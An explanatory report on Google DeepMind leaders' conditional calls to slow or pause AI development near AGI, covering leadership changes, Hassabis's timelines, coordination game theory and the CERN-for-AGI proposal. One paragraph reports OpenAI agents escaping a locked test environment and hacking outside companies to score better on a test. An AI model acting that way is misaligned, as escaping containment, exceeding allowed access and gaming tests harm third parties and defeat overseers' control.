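# Google DeepMind's leaders on slowing AI development near AGI if others do the same

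## Who speaks for Google DeepMind and what a conditional slowdown means

Google DeepMind is the division of Google that builds the Gemini AI models. Since 2025 its leaders have said in interviews, essays and conference appearances that AI development should slow as the field approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do everything a human mind can. They have usually made this conditional on rival companies and other countries slowing too. The weight of such a statement depends a good deal on who made it and when, because authority over Gemini changed hands in August 2026.

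### The company and the people

DeepMind started in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. Google later merged it with Brain, a team inside its own research arm, as Hassabis told staff at the time in *Announcing Google DeepMind*. Google belongs to the holding company Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both. So unlike the heads of its main rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, the head of Google DeepMind reports to a chief executive who also has a search engine and a cloud business to run.

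Most of the statements about slowing come from Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and was its chief executive until 5 August 2026. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for using AI to predict protein structures. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has been at DeepMind for 13 years and started its deep learning team, now runs DeepMind. Shane Legg, another co-founder, is its Chief AGI Scientist. This report later mentions Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah, whom Сизов (2026) describes as DeepMind safety researchers in *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ*.

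### The reshuffle of 5 August 2026

Pichai and Hassabis described the new roles in memos that Google published on the day of the change as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, became senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai. He oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools. Hassabis handed over his day-to-day operational duties and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, and advises Kavukcuoglu and the other leads on models and research. Neither memo gives the chair power to stop a training run or hold back a release.

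Nobody took over the title of chief executive. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), engineers at the lab said they saw this as a loss of independence, with power moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed that and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports the same worry among some employees, who pointed to the drop in rank from chief executive to senior vice president.

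Less may have changed than the titles suggest. Martin Peers argued in The Information that Kavukcuoglu, not Hassabis, had already been running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis's own memo partly supports this, describing Gemini as having been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". Reuters reported, citing a Pichai memo, that an earlier promotion had made Kavukcuoglu a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai. He also continued to report to Hassabis as chief technology officer until the August change.

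If Peers is right, someone else was already making many of the decisions about Gemini when Hassabis talked about slowing down as chief executive, so those older statements call for some caution too. But he could overrule his chief technology officer then, and as an adviser he can only try to persuade him. Since August 2026, a promise to slow Gemini would count as the company's word only if it came from Pichai, or from Kavukcuoglu with Pichai's backing. In his memo of 5 August, Pichai instead told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work", though he also praised Hassabis's plan to spend his time shaping the future of AGI.

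### Pausing, slowing and promising

A pause is a temporary stop to training or releasing more capable models. A slowdown, also called pacing in the industry, means continuing at a deliberately lower rate. Outsiders can in principle tell whether a pause is holding, because any new and more capable model breaks it. To check a slowdown, they need an agreed baseline for how fast the lab would have gone otherwise, and no such baseline exists unless someone writes one down. A pause, however, requires someone to decide when it ends.

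The effect of a slowdown also depends on whether labs slow the training of new models or their release to customers. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, he meant slowing the release of frontier models without pausing it, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Slower release gives everybody else time to prepare, but the lab can still train the next model and use it internally, including to build its successor.

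A leader who says only that "AI should slow down" could mean slowing training or slowing release. Two 2026 events reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* show why the difference matters. In April, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. This capability mattered before any customer had access to the model. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score better on a test. Delaying a release would not prevent an accident during testing. But a release slowdown is much easier to check, because outsiders can see a release date and usually cannot see a training run.

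A delay in finishing a model is not a slowdown in this sense. Gemini 3.5 Pro, for example, was months behind schedule when Hassabis changed jobs, and engineers blamed the delay on neglect of coding ability.

When Hassabis told an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if everyone joined, he was stating a preference, not making a company commitment. The remark carried weight because he was chief executive at the time, but he set no date and named no model. A company commitment would look more like a published policy stating what Google will stop doing and under what circumstances, or a signed agreement with other labs. Essays are not commitments of this kind, even when senior people write them. In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform with Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika as directors. Constantin quotes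 its notice that the pieces "should not be read as Google's official view", which applies to Hassabis's own essay there on how to govern frontier AI.

### What counts as AGI, and when Hassabis expects it

These statements apply when AGI is near, so their meaning depends on how AGI is defined and when it is expected. Hassabis has consistently used a strict definition. At Davos, he reserved the term for an AI with every mental ability that people have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He told the podcast host Harry Stebbings, in an interview transcribed in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis*, that he uses the human mind as the bar because the brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible.

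He has also proposed testing whether an AI given only the scientific knowledge humanity had before 1901 would arrive unprompted at the results Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). That is a high bar, and others use a lower one. According to 程, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman announced in September 2026, on releasing GPT-6 Astra, that humanity had entered the AGI era. Legg told the Financial Times that month that it was too early to say so. A pledge to slow down "as AGI nears" would already be overdue by Brockman's usage, while by Hassabis's it depends on his forecast, which has changed.

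In June 2025 he gave only an indirect date. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) quotes him on what AGI would make possible "beginning in 2030". His later estimates are more explicit. In the latest, from an October 2026 interview with the Wall Street Journal, he put AGI two to three years away, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻 [The Paper], 2026), *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala), and 程.

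| When | Hassabis's role | Forecast | Dates it implies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Chief executive | AGI's effects "beginning in 2030" | Around 2030 | Wilkins |
| January 2026 | Chief executive | 50% chance within the decade; also "five to 10 years" | 2031 to 2036, on the second figure | Kahn |
| April 2026 | Chief executive | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 | Versolexis, 澎湃新闻 |
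| June 2026 | Chief executive | Three to five years, give or take a year at most | 2029 to 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| October 2026 | Chair | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | 澎湃新闻, Kanchwala, 程 |

Hassabis made these remarks in conversation, so they are not a careful series of estimates, and the two January figures are a little hard to reconcile. When Stebbings asked him, apparently in April, whether AGI now looked closer than he had once thought, he answered "not really". In October he told the Wall Street Journal that he kept moving his expected date closer. Still, his range clearly moved earlier between January and October, the early end by two or three years and the late end by about seven.

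Hassabis also changed his account of how close AGI is. In January he called current systems "nowhere near" AGI and thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be necessary, listing gaps such as learning continuously and learning from a handful of examples. In the August memo he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand". A reader who takes "as AGI nears" literally could fairly conclude that Hassabis thinks the time to slow has come, or very nearly has. He has not named a capability or a date that would determine when to slow.

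### Why "I would slow if others did" is a claim about preferences

A lab that slows alone may lose, which is an obvious motive for requiring that others slow too. At Stanford in June 2026, Hassabis spoke of "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a race to the bottom among the top labs, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). But someone who says "I would slow if others did" is also claiming that they would want to slow once the others had, and that may or may not be true.

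A simple game illustrates the difference. Two labs each choose to slow or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to one lab, where higher is better, and the other lab faces the same table. The first case is the prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other lab slows | Other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab slows** | 3 | 1 |
| **This lab races** | 4 | 2 |

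A lab gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing if the other lab slows, and 2 by racing and 1 by slowing if the other lab races. Racing is better in both cases, so both labs race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. A lab with these payoffs that says it would slow if its rival did is either wrong about itself or bluffing, because it could get 4 by racing while its rival slowed. The promise therefore needs enforcement. In this table, a penalty of more than 1 point for racing would make slowing the better choice in both cases, but somebody has to be able to detect racing and impose the penalty.

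The second case is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate provided the other does.

| Assurance game | Other lab slows | Other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab slows** | 4 | 1 |
| **This lab races** | 3 | 2 |

Only the left-hand column has changed, so slowing together is now better than racing alone. What the lab should do depends on the probability *p* it assigns to the other lab slowing. On average, slowing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing is therefore better when *p* is above one half. Here "I would slow if others did" is true, but the lab lacks confidence that its rival will slow. Inspections or a credible public agreement could provide that confidence without any penalty for racing.

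The one-half figure depends on the payoffs chosen. If being left behind were a disaster, worth −3 instead of 1, the lab would need to be more than five-sixths sure that its rival would slow down before slowing made sense.

Axios calls the labs' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer slowing together, while any lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables, which differ in whether a lab would rather race while the others slow than slow with them. The first table is plausible because so much money is at stake. By Axios's figures, a record one-third of American wealth is in shares whose value depends on the AI boom. Fear of the technology is a reason to choose the second. The DeepMind Institute's launch essay, which Hassabis and Legg signed, warns of losing control of future self-improving systems, and a lab that lost control would gain little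 from winning the race. Hassabis could quite possibly be in the assurance game while Alphabet, as a company, is in the prisoner's dilemma, in which case his sincerity would be weak evidence of what Google will do.

An outsider also can't tell from a lab's words which game it is in. In both tables, a lab that intends to race still gains if its rival slows, so it has a reason to sound cooperative. Acts that require a lab to give something up, such as letting inspectors see training runs, are better evidence. If the prisoner's dilemma is the right model, Hassabis needs an enforcer, but he is wary of the most obvious one, government. According to 澎湃新闻, he told the Wall Street Journal that legislating before people understand the technology would almost certainly produce the wrong rules, and that wrong rules are worse than none.

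A conditional slowdown is harder to coordinate when there are more rivals. Suppose a lab has five serious rivals, each of which will join a slowdown with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, and a single holdout is enough to make it fail. The chance that all five join is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, which is only just above the one-half threshold in the assurance game. With seven rivals the chance falls to 48%, below the threshold, so even a lab that sincerely wants to slow down does better to race.

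That result depends heavily on the assumption that the labs decide independently. Labs watch one another, and a single law or verified agreement could get them all to slow down together, which would raise the chance for the group towards the 90% for each member. The assumption that one holdout would prevent a slowdown is also too strict, since a small lab far behind the frontier might not matter much, though a large one in a country outside the agreement would.

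## The proposal for a CERN for AGI, and Davos in January 2025

Hassabis, who was chief executive throughout this period, first wanted to solve the problem of too many rivals by having only one lab work on AGI. With no competitors, that lab could take as long over the last steps as safety required. The plan failed, but his later proposal for an international research centre keeps much of it and has some of the same weaknesses.

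### One lab for everybody

Much of what outsiders know about DeepMind's early plans comes from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. The book therefore relies on Hassabis's memory, though Mallaby also interviewed other people.

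According to Mallaby, Hassabis hoped for a "singleton," in which one lab would develop AGI for humanity and make sure it was safe before releasing it. *Book review*, a discussion of the biography on the forum LessWrong, compares the plan to the Manhattan Project, with the best developers on a single team.

For that to work, everyone else who could build AGI had to join or stay out. TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023) recounts that in 2015 two of DeepMind's earliest investors, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, instead funded a rival, OpenAI. *Book review* treats the founding of OpenAI as the end of the singleton. Rosa Del Mar (2026), a summary of remarks by Mallaby, dates the damage to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Both could be right, because after 2015 DeepMind had a serious competitor but could still hope that neither lab would release much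 before it was ready. DeepMind and Anthropic were holding back chatbots because the systems produced toxic and false text. OpenAI was less reluctant to release one, and Hassabis described the result as rivals having "parked the tanks on our front lawn".

TIME, citing the Wall Street Journal, noted that DeepMind spent years negotiating with Alphabet for a legal structure that would keep any single company from controlling its AI, and that Alphabet ended the talks in 2021. So even if DeepMind had remained the only serious lab, an Alphabet subsidiary would have owned the AGI it built on behalf of humanity, which gave anyone who distrusted Google a reason to start a second lab.

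### Calls for caution in 2022 and 2023

In March 2022, on DeepMind's podcast, host Hannah Fry asked Hassabis whether the company had a responsibility to pause at some point. "Potentially," he said. He imagined a "gray zone" before AGI in which it might be best to stop pushing for better performance and examine the systems in minute detail. Researchers could perhaps prove mathematically what the systems could and couldn't do. He wanted the world's best scientists to help, which he called "Avengers assembled", and he had already raised the idea with the mathematician Terence Tao.

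He also told Fry what he would look out for on the way to AGI: a truly original idea from an AI, a new scientific theory that holds up, or an AI choosing its own problem to solve. This is the closest he has come to naming a trigger for a pause, though he attached no rule to these signs. He did not mention rivals, so the condition that everyone else must slow down too, prominent in his later statements, is missing here. Perhaps he took their cooperation for granted, or perhaps DeepMind, eight months before ChatGPT, still felt far enough ahead to stop by itself.

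TIME published Hassabis's warning on 12 January 2023, but he had given the interview in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, as Perrigo recalled in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025). "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," Hassabis said. He thought AI was close to producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and he urged competitors to take more care. He compared some people in the field to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. He repeated the point in Toronto in October 2023, when he called for the scientific method instead of Silicon Valley's habit of breaking things and fixing them afterwards, according to Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at 'a pivotal moment in human history'* (2023).

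The profile also describes how DeepMind weighed caution against publishing its Chinchilla research in early 2022. The research showed that developers had trained many leading models inefficiently and explained how to get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis said the company's internal ethics board had discussed whether publication would help less scrupulous firms build powerful systems without safeguards. DeepMind published anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". By similar reasoning, a lab that is willing to slow down if others do can decide to go ahead because it expects that they won't.

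DeepMind was also holding back its own chatbot, Sparrow, while it worked on features such as citing sources, and was considering a limited test in 2023. After ChatGPT changed the timetable, Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, merged DeepMind with Brain the following month and released the first Gemini models in December.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and Legg signed it, as did Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The statement helped make the subject respectable in politics, and that November the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. But the May statement did not ask its signatories to do anything in particular,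 and all the labs continued developing AI.

### Davos, Paris and after

Hassabis seems to have added little to his position on slowing at Davos in January 2025. The Davos remark people usually quote, supporting a pause if everyone joined, came a year later. His 2025 joint appearance with Amodei was in Paris, as its moderator recalled in a transcript published by Gee (2026) in *Letters #314/315*.

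During the week of the 2025 Davos meeting, Semafor published *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize* (Albergotti, 2025), a long interview that covered chips, data and digital assistants but not slowing down. When Albergotti asked how closely he watched competitors, Hassabis said a lab has to plan its hardware quite a few years out and size those plans with competitors in mind. Google's chip designers were working two or three years ahead. This is a practical obstacle to any conditional slowdown, because a lab has to commit much of the money for its next models before it can know whether its rivals will hold back. By the time it knows, it owns chips that it will want to use.

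Hassabis was more direct in February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, where he told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). He said norms and rules would matter more as AGI got closer, "but it has to be international", since otherwise nations would compete. He was pessimistic about international cooperation. "Just look at climate," he said. "There seems to be less cooperation." At the summit, the United States and Britain refused to sign a communiqué that critics had already faulted for containing nothing enforceable. Hassabis wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society to take part, but Axios reported that he had no specific plan for bringing them together.

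In April he told Perrigo that cooperation kept him up at night, "not just between countries, but also between companies and researchers", as the field approached the final steps to AGI. He wanted international standards for how developers build these systems, what goals they give them and how people use them. Earlier in the same interview, however, he had said that only more technology, including AI, would solve climate change, because he did not expect collective action to come quickly enough. These views are hard to reconcile, because making AI safe requires the same governments to cooperate on a shorter deadline. One could reply that an AI agreement needs fewer parties, since only a handful of companies and countries can build frontier models, whereas almost everybody emits carbon.

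### From a safety centre to a CERN for AGI

The proposal for new international bodies developed over several years, and its central piece changed its job along the way.

| When | What Hassabis wanted | Job of the joint research effort |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | A gathering of the world's best scientists | Examine advanced systems during a pause |
| October 2023 | A scientific panel first, later a CERN-like centre, perhaps one day an inspectorate | Research AI safety |
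| 2024 | A "CERN for AI" | Carry out the final few years of work on AGI |
| 2025 | A CERN-like centre, an inspectorate and a body like the United Nations | Research at the frontier of AGI development |

The 2023 panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reports that Hassabis wanted bodies like the IPCC and CERN, and notes that the former Google executive Eric Schmidt and DeepMind's third co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had recently promoted the IPCC idea too. In a Guardian interview at the time, Hassabis described the CERN-like part as a centre for safety research. Such a centre could exist alongside the companies, study their models and publish its findings. The companies would only have to give it some access.

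By 2024, when he returned to Fry's podcast, he wanted the last stage of AGI development to happen at the CERN-like centre. This was a far bigger request than before, because whoever completes the final steps has the AGI. He saw the centre as a way to agree on a safe design, after which different countries and people could have their own AI systems.

The 2025 version of the proposal is the fullest. A research centre would develop AGI as safely as possible, and a second body would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) reports these two parts. Above them, a body like the United Nations would give many countries a say in how to use the systems. The centre would depend on the inspectors to find out whether anyone outside was racing it. Without the third body, the scientists who built AGI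 would also decide how to use it.

So far governments have created only something like the 2023 panel. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI to assess evidence, but it has no power to inspect labs or slow them down.

### How CERN works, and what an AGI centre could copy

CERN is a treaty organisation near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 to build particle accelerators none of them could easily afford alone. It now has about 25 member states, which contribute roughly in proportion to national income. Each has one vote on the council that sets the programme and the budget. The budget is somewhat over a billion Swiss francs a year. CERN's staff run the accelerators, and thousands of visiting physicists from universities around the world run the experiments. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish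 its results.

CERN presumably appeals to Hassabis because scientists from countries that don't get on have worked there for decades on the same very expensive machine, and separate teams check one another's discoveries before anyone announces them. But CERN was founded to help Europe catch up with American physics, and it has never had to slow anyone's research.

Computing power is the first difficulty. Alphabet spent about $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly for servers and data centres. CERN's annual budget would cover about a week of that. Governments could spend far more than they do on physics, but they would still need years to build the data centres. An AGI centre that started soon would therefore have to rent or requisition computers from the companies it was meant to replace. Chatham House, a London policy institute that has examined the idea, lists computing power,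 funding and a settled relationship to companies and states among the things such a body would need.

Those companies would also have to stop their own frontier work, or the centre would be one more competitor. CERN offers no precedent for this, because Fermilab, near Chicago, ran a rival accelerator until 2011 and also searched for the Higgs boson. The competition probably helped physics. A stricter design for AI would ban advanced development outside the joint project and require cloud-computing providers to block any training run above a set size. Providers already track how much computing their customers use, so the rule would need few new systems. It would work less well for a company like Google, which trains on its own chips in its own data centres and would be policing itself unless inspectors checked its work.

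Hassabis does not spell out what would happen to Gemini in any version of his proposal. He may also not be able to promise anything. When Google bought DeepMind, he obtained a pledge that the company would never use its AI for military or weapons purposes, but by 2025 Google was selling that AI to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis told Perrigo that he did not feel he had compromised. He said the world had become more dangerous and comparable technology was now widely available. A promise to hand over the final steps to AGI would face the same pressures, with much more money at stake.

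CERN's rule of open results would be reckless for an AGI centre because it would mean publishing model weights, the numbers set during training that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and can often strip out its safeguards. Hassabis seems to agree. He told TIME in the 2023 profile that AI labs might soon have to end their culture of open publication, because some readers, including nation states, took from it without contributing. In his 2024 conversation with Fry, he called releasing an open model a one-way door, since nobody can recall it. The centre could publish its safety methods and test results while keeping the weights on guarded machines. But governments that had paid for the weights would still want their own access, and each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

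The United States and China are not members of CERN, but both send scientists there under separate agreements. That works well enough for particle physics, but if either country stayed out of an AGI centre, the centre's most important competitor would be outside it. CERN is also subject to politics, and ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

The other two models would be hard to apply to the United States and China. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA carries out full inspections in states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers, including both countries, accept inspectors only at sites they choose to offer. An AI inspectorate would matter most in those two countries. Both also hold vetoes on the UN Security Council, so a decision-making body that copied the Council could not restrain either against its will.

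### Whether a joint project would slow anything

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, makes a case for pooling the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. The main attraction is that the partners would have little reason to cut corners to beat one another. A project with a long lead could also use some of that lead to improve safety, as the singleton was supposed to do.

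But this removes the pressure only among those who join. If a capable rival stays outside, the race continues with a larger team on one side. A project that combines the best researchers with most of the chips might well reach AGI sooner than any of its members would have alone. The Manhattan Project is an uncomfortable comparison, because the United States pooled its scientists to go faster, fearing a German bomb, and continued the work after Germany surrendered.

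Some people who want a CERN for AI want speed. *CERN for AI*, a report from the Brussels think tank CFG, presents a joint European project as a way to compete in a market that now requires more investment than Europeans can make separately. It quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposing a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. This reasoning is closer to why governments founded CERN. Political support for "a CERN for AI" is therefore poor evidence of support for a slower, shared approach to AGI.

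The most common objection to the proposal is that it will never happen. At Davos in January 2026, the moderator told Amodei that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are in the real world", according to Gee's transcript. Amodei did not defend the idea. He said he would like more time, but that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He preferred to stop selling them chips instead.

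Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* answers part of this. It focuses on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States, which would not need China's signature. It also argues for working out the best version in advance, in case an event suddenly shifts political opinion and makes an international project much more likely. The second argument is convincing, because planning takes few resources and governments that start designing an institution in the middle of a crisis will probably design a bad one. The smaller coalition is harder to reconcile with what Hassabis wants. He said at Davos in 2026 that a pause by the West alone would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. A coalition that controlled most of the advanced chips might have enough of a lead to slow down anyway, but its safety would then depend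 on that lead and on how well export controls held.

The journalist Robert Wright, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), raised a different doubt. He wrote that supporting a pause that all one's rivals must join is "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects them to join soon. The same applies to proposing an institution that nobody expects governments to build. In Hassabis's favour, in 2022 he was already talking about a pause and a scientific gathering, before there was much public pressure to do so, and the full proposal would take the most valuable part of Google's AI work out of Google's control. But Google would lose that work only if the proposal were carried out, and making the proposal has not required Google to give up anything.

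### What Google DeepMind did about it

There is no public sign that Google DeepMind has taken any steps to found such a centre, like drafting a charter, offering computing power or staff, or saying on what terms it would transfer its own frontier work.

In 2023, some of Google DeepMind's policy researchers worked with outside academics on designs for four kinds of international AI institution, including a safety research project modeled on CERN. They noted that the project might draw safety researchers away from the labs building the most advanced systems, and that those labs might be reluctant to let it examine their models. A later report on the subject, CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, includes Sébastien Krier, who works on policy development and strategy at Google DeepMind, in a list of experts. His inclusion shows individual interest and doesn't bind his employer.

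The company's own account of its plans was more modest. In April 2025, the month Hassabis spoke to Perrigo about the final steps to AGI, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) said that AGI could arrive within the coming years and promised "collaboration with the wider AI community". A lab can collaborate by sharing research and comparing methods without slowing work on its next model.

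By July 2026 Hassabis was proposing a watchdog that far fewer parties would have to agree to. As he described it in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), it would answer only to the US government, and the companies would keep building the models themselves.

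## Davos in January 2026: support for a pause if everyone joined

Hassabis attended the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026 as chief executive of Google DeepMind. That week he said twice in public that slower progress towards AGI would be better. On stage with Amodei, he wished for a slightly slower pace, and in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, he said he thought he would advocate a pause if everyone else agreed to one. Campaigners have cited his answer to Chang ever since, but it was a brief reply to a hypothetical question and lacked most of what a usable commitment would need.

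### The interview with Emily Chang

Chang spoke to Hassabis for 26 minutes at Bloomberg House on 20 January, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). They talked mostly about Google's competitive position, robotics, China and the route to AGI. Robert Wright's *Hassabis on the future of AI* gives the fullest wording of the exchange about pausing. Chang asked Hassabis to imagine that all the other big AI companies were willing to "pause" the development of bigger models, "to give regulation time to catch up" and to let society adjust. Chang then asked, "Would you advocate for that?"

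"I think so," Hassabis said, though he did not go on to describe a pause. He said he was already on record about what he wanted, and that he had always dreamed of the field collaborating scientifically near "this threshold moment of AGI arriving". He then raised his CERN idea, in which philosophers, social scientists and economists would join the technologists. But he said a pause "kind of needs international collaboration", because it would be no use for one company, one nation or even the whole West to stop unless the world agreed, "at least on some kind of minimum standards". He called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment" and said that would have to change.

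He also told Chang that Chinese companies were perhaps only six months behind the frontier, and called ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, the most capable. But he said the Chinese companies had not yet shown that they could innovate beyond the frontier, and that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had built partly on the outputs of Western models.

This assessment fits badly with the claim that a Western pause would be useless. If Chinese labs mostly follow Western ones, a pause in the West would probably slow them too, since after about six months they would have nobody left to catch up with. Hassabis could reply that nobody knows how long they would take to advance on their own, and that he would be risking Google's position on the assumption that a rival lacks originality. That is a reasonable worry, but it only shows that a Western pause would be risky.

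### The session with Amodei

The World Economic Forum's session was called "The Day After AGI", and Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, moderated it. The Forum published a transcript made with speech recognition, and Gee published another. Hassabis brought up a slower pace himself, after Minton Beddoes asked whether a popular backlash could push governments into doing "stupid things". He agreed that it could, then turned to the competition between companies and between "US and China primarily". He said some international understanding was "vitally needed" and gave the example of minimum safety standards for deployment. He also said it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" than the field was predicting, slower even than his own forecast, so that society could get this right, but that this "would require some coordination".

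"I prefer your timelines," Amodei replied. He thought AI might outdo people at everything within one or two years, while Hassabis was saying five to ten. Both men wanted to go slower, but Amodei was wishing for a much bigger change, since matching Hassabis's forecast would add at least three years to his own. He asked why the labs couldn't slow to Hassabis's timeline. "Well, you could just slow down," Minton Beddoes said. Amodei said the labs couldn't while geopolitical adversaries kept going. If American companies didn't sell chips to China, he added, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

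Neither of them said how they would arrange a pause. If Hassabis was right about a six-month lead, Google DeepMind and the American labs could have tried a joint delay of a month or two without any Chinese company overtaking them. OpenAI and the others would have had to join, but they are a far smaller group than the whole world.

At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should perhaps hope AGI takes a little longer. "I would prefer that," Hassabis said. "I think that would be better for the world." Minton Beddoes answered, "Well, you guys could do something about that." *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, in Shakeel Hashim's newsletter Transformer, attributed Hassabis's remark to Amodei, but both transcripts identify the speaker as Hassabis. Earlier in the session, Hassabis had said, as a sign of progress, that Google was "getting used to shipping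 our models more and more quickly" into its products.

He had been less guarded just before the meeting. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reports him saying that shortages of memory chips and a decline in open research were holding the industry back. "Look, it may be a good thing that it's not as fast," Hassabis said, without attaching any condition. A shortage also slows his rivals without anyone having to negotiate.

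### What he agreed to, clause by clause

Chang asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if everyone else joined, assuming that the hardest part, getting them to agree, was already done. He agreed in three words, then spent much of his answer explaining why that assumption doesn't hold.

She asked whether Hassabis would "advocate" a pause, so he agreed to recommend one. A chief executive can recommend an industry-wide pause while his lab keeps training until the pause begins. He did not say what Google would do if its rivals stopped.

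It is also unclear who "everyone" is. In Wright's paraphrase of the question, the other parties are the big AI companies. In Transformer's account, Chang asked about every company and every country, and Hassabis spoke of the whole world. Taken literally, this means any small state or university lab could block a pause by refusing to join. A more sensible reading covers anyone who could reach the frontier before the pause ended, a group that grows with the length of the pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think a deal between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. On those figures,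 the leading Western labs could manage a three-month pause by themselves, but a one-year pause would need China, and a five-year pause would need almost every country with a large data centre.

Hassabis's phrase about minimum standards loosens the condition further. Countries could agree on minimum standards without anyone pausing, and the standards he mentioned in the session with Amodei were for deployment, so they would not restrict training. He may have meant that common standards would be enough to make a pause worthwhile, or that he would settle for standards instead of a pause.

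Wright's version would stop the development of bigger models. A ban on size alone would still let labs improve models by training existing ones further and by finding better algorithms. In Hassabis's own CERN version, the final steps to AGI would continue, but more carefully and in a different institution.

Chang said what the pause would be for but not how long it would last, and Hassabis did not suggest a length. Length matters a lot to him, judging by what he has said about an earlier proposal. In March 2023 an open letter called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Hassabis refused to sign, and the LessWrong user williamkiely has posted Hassabis's explanation from Mallaby's biography. "Who would have monitored it?" Hassabis asked, and he said that a pause by the signatories alone was no use without the rest of the world, including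 China.

He also argued that a pause could make things worse. If it lasted ten years while chips kept improving, a talented programmer in a garage might have the power of a data centre by the time it ended. The race would then include "random actors" instead of a few leading labs whose heads know one another. Chang's hypothetical addresses his complaint about who takes part, but this argument applies even if every lab complies. He did not mention it at Davos. To be consistent, he would have to want either a short pause or one that restricts chips as well as models.

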